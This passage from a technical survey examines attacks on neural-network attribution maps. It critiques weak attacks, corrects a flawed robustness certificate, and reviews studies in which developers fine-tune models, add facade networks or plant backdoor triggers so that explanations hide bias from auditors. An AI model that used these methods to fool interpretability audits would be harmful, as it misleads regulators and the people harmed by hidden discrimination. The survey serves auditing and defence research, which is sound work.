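Removing the normalisation allowed the learning rate to help again, lowering the last-layer score from 0.47 to 0.33, which is still worse than the standard transformer's 0.14. The researchers present this change as a test of their explanation, not a finished defence. They also trained all their networks from scratch, so someone with a pretrained model would have to retrain it to benefit.

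### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack that succeeds shows that a damaging perturbation exists. An attack that fails shows only that one search didn't find one.

The search may simply have been too short. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how much random perturbations change the maps, and for the ResNet-50 on Imagenette the comparison is surprising:

| Training | Gradient, attack | Gradient, random | IG, attack | IG, random |
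|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Softplus added after training | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The worst perturbation within a given limit must do at least as much damage as an average one. Yet in every row, random perturbations changed the IG maps at least twice as much as the attack did, probably because the attack's ten small steps covered at most a tenth of the permitted distance, while the random perturbations were larger.

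The large learning rate still helps, since sensitivity to random perturbations also fell, from 0.23 to 0.15 for the gradient. But the low attack scores aren't worst cases for perturbations of that size. The score of 0.00 for softplus added after training is especially misleading.

A search can also stall because its gradients are zero. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before computing the map. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the attacker's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The map can still change abruptly when a pixel crosses a rounding threshold. An attacker can often find these changes by leaving out the rounding when computing gradients and putting it back when checking the result.

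The same kind of problem affects ReLU networks, where the attacker needs softplus or another substitute to get useful second derivatives. A defence that makes the substitute less accurate can make the attacker's search fail without making the attribution map any more stable.

Finally, the attack may target a different map from the one being defended. For example, Zaher and colleagues tested their curved path with images made to fool IG's straight path. To test an averaged map properly, the attacker has to differentiate the average itself.

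A few checks can expose a weak attack. An effective attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size, and more steps or a larger perturbation limit shouldn't make it less successful. With no limit, it should nearly always succeed, because it could turn the image into a different photograph of the same class. Researchers can also test the defended network with perturbations made for an undefended one. If these work better than perturbations made by attacking the defended network directly, the direct search has failed.

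### Guarantees that need no attack

A certificate removes the need for a search by proving a limit that holds for every perturbation up to a given size. Wang and Kong aimed to prove such a limit for a smoothed map s(x), the average of the ordinary maps over all points within distance r of x. Distance is the length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to any pixel. The approach applies to any attribution method whose maps have a limited length, and the experiments use IG.

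Consider two inputs x and x̃ that are at most ε apart. The points averaged for each one form a ball of radius r, and if r is greater than ε/2 the balls overlap. Points in the overlap contribute equally to both averages, so only the other points can make the two maps differ. If no ordinary map is longer than M, the smoothed map changes by at most

A = M · V_U / V_S

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the total volume outside the overlap. The ratio runs from 0 for identical balls to 2 for balls that don't overlap.

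This part of the argument is correct. Wang and Kong then convert it into a limit on the cosine similarity between the two smoothed maps:

cos(s(x), s(x̃)) ≥ ‖s(x)‖ / √(‖s(x)‖² + A²)

For MNIST digits with ε = 0.5, the published values for an ordinary network rise from 0.30 at r = 0.5 to 0.51 at r = 3.5. The best value, 0.64, is for a network trained to produce stable maps. On ImageNet with the same ε, the values range from 0.26 to 0.30. Even at face value, these limits are loose, since a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73°.

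However, the conversion is wrong because it covers only changes at right angles to the original map. A change of the same length that also shortens the map can turn it further or even reverse it.

The one-feature network f(x) = |x| shows this. Its slope is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The inputs −0.25 and 0.25 have the same output. With r = 1, the map at −0.25 is the average slope from −1.25 to 0.75, which is −0.25, and the map at 0.25 is the average slope from −0.75 to 1.25, which is 0.25. The two maps have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1, but the formula with M = 1 and A = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.45.

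The correct limit is

cos(s(x), s(x̃)) ≥ √(1 − A² / ‖s(x)‖²)

and it applies only if A is smaller than ‖s(x)‖. Otherwise the change can be long enough to reverse the map, and the argument gives no guarantee.

A smoothed map can't be longer than M, so the corrected formula gives a guarantee only if A is below M. This requires the balls to share more than half their volume. In high dimensions, balls overlap very little unless they are much larger than the distance between their centres. For MNIST with ε = 0.5 and r = 3.5, the most favourable setting in the paper, the overlap is about 5%. For ImageNet it is practically zero. So the corrected formula gives no guarantee at any of the published settings.

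Wang and Kong's attacks on 200,000 perturbed digits per setting never violated their formula. The smoothed maps of real digits may well be stable, but the general formula is false, and these attacks couldn't reveal that.

A larger radius would make the corrected formula usable in principle. For the balls to share half their volume, the typical noise per pixel must be about 0.74 times ε, the length of the entire perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, the noise is about 95 of 255 grey levels. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph changes each pixel by only a third of a grey level. An attack that changes every pixel by 8 levels has a length of about 12.

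The certificate requires no attack steps, but it does require a very large number of samples, because the limit applies to the exact average over the ball, which software can only estimate. Wang and Kong use 100,000 random points by default, so the typical error is at most about M/316, and a strict certificate has to allow for it. With 50 path points, one smoothed IG map would take 5 million gradients, or about 10 hours on the 2017 GPU from the earlier estimates.

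## Manipulating the model instead of the input

An explanation attack takes the network as given and searches for an input that gets a misleading map. Whoever supplies the network has another option, which is to change its weights so that ordinary, unaltered inputs get misleading maps. Baniecki and Biecek describe this as replacing the weights θ with θ′ so that, for every input x in the data,

h_θ′(x) ≠ h_θ(x) and f_θ′(x) ≈ f_θ(x)

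*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a regulator who checks an income-prediction model for accuracy and for reliance on race. The developer discovers that the model is biased and, instead of fixing it, adjusts the weights until the attribution maps no longer show the bias. The regulator never sees the original model, so they can't compare its maps with the altered ones.

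### Fine-tuning a network to mislead

Heo and colleagues start with a pretrained image classifier and continue training it on

L = L_C + λ · L_F

Here L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_F measures how far the maps are from what the manipulator wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. Gradient descent changes the model's weights and leaves the images unchanged.

"Passive fooling" makes attribution maps uninformative. The location version moves the scores to the border of every picture. The top-k and centre-mass versions reuse the objectives of Ghorbani and colleagues. "Active fooling" swaps the explanations of two classes. The researchers built composite pictures that each contained an African elephant and a firetruck. They used 1,100 of these to train networks to highlight the firetruck when explaining "elephant" and the elephant when explaining "firetruck".

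They tested passive fooling on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the share of images with successfully altered maps, where the attribution method is the one used in L_F:

| Fooling | Attribution method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Location | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
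| Top-k | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Centre-mass | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |

The researchers set the success thresholds partly by looking at the maps, so the exact percentages depend to some extent on their judgement. Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 held-out composites, it swapped about 95% of the relevance-propagation maps on VGG19 but at most 4% of maps on DenseNet121.

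Heo and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of around two percentage points on all 50,000 validation images. The largest drop, on ResNet50, was from 76.1% to 73.0%. A regulator who had only the manipulated network would probably not find an accuracy of 73% suspicious.

The effect sometimes carried over to other attribution methods. Location fooling aimed at relevance propagation on ResNet50 also altered 81% of simple gradient maps and 42% of Grad-CAM maps. But when the researchers aimed it at Grad-CAM, under 1% of the maps from the other two methods changed. An auditor who compares several methods might therefore catch some manipulations and miss others.

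Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps could be accurate. They altered pixels in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the prediction deteriorated. With the order from the original maps, it deteriorated almost equally fast on the original and the manipulated DenseNet121. With the order from the manipulated maps, it deteriorated more slowly than with a random order on both. The manipulated DenseNet121 therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new maps were wrong.

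### Gradients in directions the data never take

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why a model's explanations can be manipulated so freely. Real data usually occupy only a thin part of the input space. For example, most independent changes to a photograph's pixels produce noise, not another photograph. Training and test accuracy depend only on the network's outputs on the data, so its slope in directions that lead away from the data can change without affecting accuracy.

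Two features are enough to show this. Suppose that x₂ = x₁ for every data point, and that the honest model is f = x₁, which ignores the second feature. The manipulator replaces it with

f̃(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + a · (x₂ − x₁)

The bracket is zero for all the data, so the two models give the same output on every data point for any value of a. The gradient, however, is (1 − a, a). For the input (2, 2) and an IG baseline of (0, 0):

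| a | Output | Gradient | IG | Gradient projected onto the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | 2 | (−9, 10) | (−18, 20) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With a = 1, all the credit moves to a feature that the unmanipulated model never used. Completeness holds in every row, so it doesn't protect against this manipulation. Attribution robustness doesn't either, because a map can be perfectly stable and still misleading. All of these models are linear, so their gradients are the same at every input.

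The manipulator can change the two derivatives but not their sum, which is always 1 because moving along the line has to change the output at the original rate. A target such as (−1, −1) is therefore impossible.

Anders and colleagues generalise this to data on a d-dimensional curved surface inside a space of D features. They prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier that gives identical outputs on the data and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This bound assumes axes that line up with the data, and maps scaled so that every component along those axes lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For Fashion-MNIST, they estimate that d is 30, and D is 784, so the bound is 0.038. The theorem also covers gradient times input and a version of relevance propagation, but not integrated gradients.

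Their loan example is closer to what a dishonest lender might do. A model weighs gender (1 or −1) at 0.9 and income at 0.1. The lender adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. This is always zero for real applicants. For a man with an income of 0.5 on the model's scale, the contributions change as follows:

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
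|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.95 |

Gender's share of the total absolute attribution falls from 95% to 0.2%. An auditor who sees the raw numbers might question two huge contributions that cancel out, but a chart scaled to 100% does not show their size.

### Projecting the map onto the data

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the two-feature example, this means replacing both derivatives with their average, and the manipulation then has no effect (last column of the first table). In the loan example, the projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, so gender is visible again.

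However, projection divides the credit equally between the features of the unmanipulated two-feature model, even though that model used only x₁. If two features always move together, neither the data nor a projected map can show which of them a model uses. That could matter if one is a protected characteristic and the other a close proxy for it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) similarly warns that the part of a map along the data always has a visible structure but doesn't necessarily explain the prediction.

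Real images also require estimating the data's directions at each input. For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through neighbouring training images. CIFAR-10 images were too sparse for that, so they used autoencoders, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They say that estimating the directions for ImageNet is challenging and takes a lot of computation. IG adds a further difficulty because most points on its path are not realistic images. Anders and colleagues use the directions at the input for the whole path, which worked in their experiments but is not guaranteed to work in general.

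They also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. These maps moved towards the target much less than ordinary maps did.

### How well Integrated Gradients holds up

Heo and colleagues didn't test IG. They did try to fool SmoothGrad, which also averages gradients over many points, and had to give up about 10% of top-5 accuracy to get convincing results.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found IG harder to manipulate than the simple gradient on text. They trained a small "facade" network with nearly constant outputs but steep gradients at the first word of the text, then added its outputs to those of a normal language model. In sentiment classification, the share of validation sentences whose first word got the highest score rose from 8.3% to 99.5% for the simple gradient, but only from 2.2% to 2.8% for IG.

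Completeness helps explain the difference. The facade's output hardly changes between the baseline and the input, so its IG scores add up to almost nothing, even if its local gradients are large. These small scores can still dominate if the normal model's scores are small too. When the researchers also trained the normal model to have small gradients, the figure for IG rose to 47.8%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reached only 5.6%.

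Fine-tuning can do more damage to IG. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks so that the map for every image resembled the number 42. The manipulated maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target. When the attack was aimed at IG, accuracy fell from 94.72% to 94.65% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.47% to 91.62% on CIFAR-10.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues manipulated models trained on tables of personal data by penalising the derivative of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature. A hundred training updates were enough to make that feature look unimportant. In a census data set, IG ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the manipulation and about 5 afterwards. Five other attribution methods gave similar results, and the effect also held for people outside the training data.

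These maps may be accurate, unlike the ones that Heo and colleagues produced, because the penalty does make the model less sensitive to gender. But Dimanov and colleagues show with a small example that a model can ignore a feature completely and still treat the groups very differently, because other features differ between them. A low score for gender is therefore not proof of fairness, even if the map is accurate.

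### The same trick against LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are attribution methods that don't need gradients. They alter some of an input's features, record the model's outputs on the altered copies, and fit a simple model to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the fact that many altered copies look unlike real data. They train a detector to recognise them and build a model that

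- uses the biased classifier if the input looks real
- uses a harmless classifier if the input looks altered

On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, the biased classifier used only race. With one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every held-out defendant, and SHAP did so for 84%. Hiding the bias did not change the model's decisions in the LIME experiments, but hiding it from SHAP removed some of the bias. The model built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on only 91% of defendants, and on 75% of cases in a data set about crime in communities.

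The inputs along IG's path, such as darkened photographs, are often unrealistic too. In principle, a supplier could make a network behave differently on such inputs, although Slack and colleagues left gradient-based methods to future work.

### Paying once

An attack on inputs takes N × R × P × m × c gradient computations, so its cost grows with every image. Manipulating a model takes a fixed amount of training, T. After that, testing another image requires only its ordinary maps from the original and the manipulated network:

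cost = T + 2 · N · m

Suppose, for illustration, that someone fine-tunes a network against IG with ten passes through 50,000 images, 50 path points per image and 4 gradient computations per path point. Then T is 100 million. The table compares this with the settings of the first input attack, using 100 path points for all the test maps:

| Images tested | Attacking every image | Manipulating the model once |
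|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 gradients | 100 million |
| 100 | 6 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 60 million | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 600 million | 102 million |
| 50,000 | 3 billion | 110 million |

Attacking the input and manipulating the model take the same amount of computation at about 1,700 images. For a single image, attacking the input takes far less. For the whole ImageNet validation set, manipulating the model takes less than a twentieth of the computation, and only 10 million of its 110 million gradients are used for testing. In a real deception, the manipulator would compute even less, because the auditor computes the maps.

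As with input attacks, testing more images can't make up for testing few networks. Heo and colleagues tested 10,000 images, but their study isn't more thorough for that reason than one that attacked 512. Each extra image took very little computation, whereas each further network adds another T when the attack manipulates the model. Dimanov and colleagues averaged over ten random initialisations, which is much easier with small networks on tabular data.

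Success rates also measure different things in the two kinds of attack. A 90% rate for an input attack means that a search found a damaging perturbation for 90% of images, while for model manipulation it means that 90% of ordinary images already have misleading maps.

### Who controls the model and who controls the input

To attack an input, someone must be able to change it before it reaches the model. The attacker could be the person who submits it or someone who tampers with a hospital's scans on the way. The iterative attacks also require the network's weights, although the attack by Pesce and colleagues needs only its predictions and explanations.

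Manipulating the model requires control over its weights or its training. The developer has this control, as does a contractor who trains the model. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) also consider an intruder who replaces a deployed model. A lender that wants to hide discrimination can alter its model, so it has little reason to alter each application. But an outsider who wants to mislead a physician about a single scan may have no access to the weights.

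Noppel and colleagues combine model and input manipulation. They fine-tune a network to behave normally until an input contains a particular marker, which triggers an explanation chosen by the attacker and, optionally, a chosen prediction. The training again has to be done only once, and afterwards anyone who knows the marker can attack a new image without computing any gradients.

Defences against input attacks don't prevent model manipulation. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained network, and adding small random noise to a manipulated network's weights didn't expose or undo the change. For LIME and SHAP, Baniecki and Biecek list defences that keep the altered copies closer to real data or filter out abnormal ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that such strategies can't eliminate the deception in general.

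An auditor can still measure any discrimination in the model's decisions, because the manipulator wants to preserve those decisions on real data. In the loan example, comparing approval rates for men and women with the same income would expose the bias, whatever the attribution map showed.
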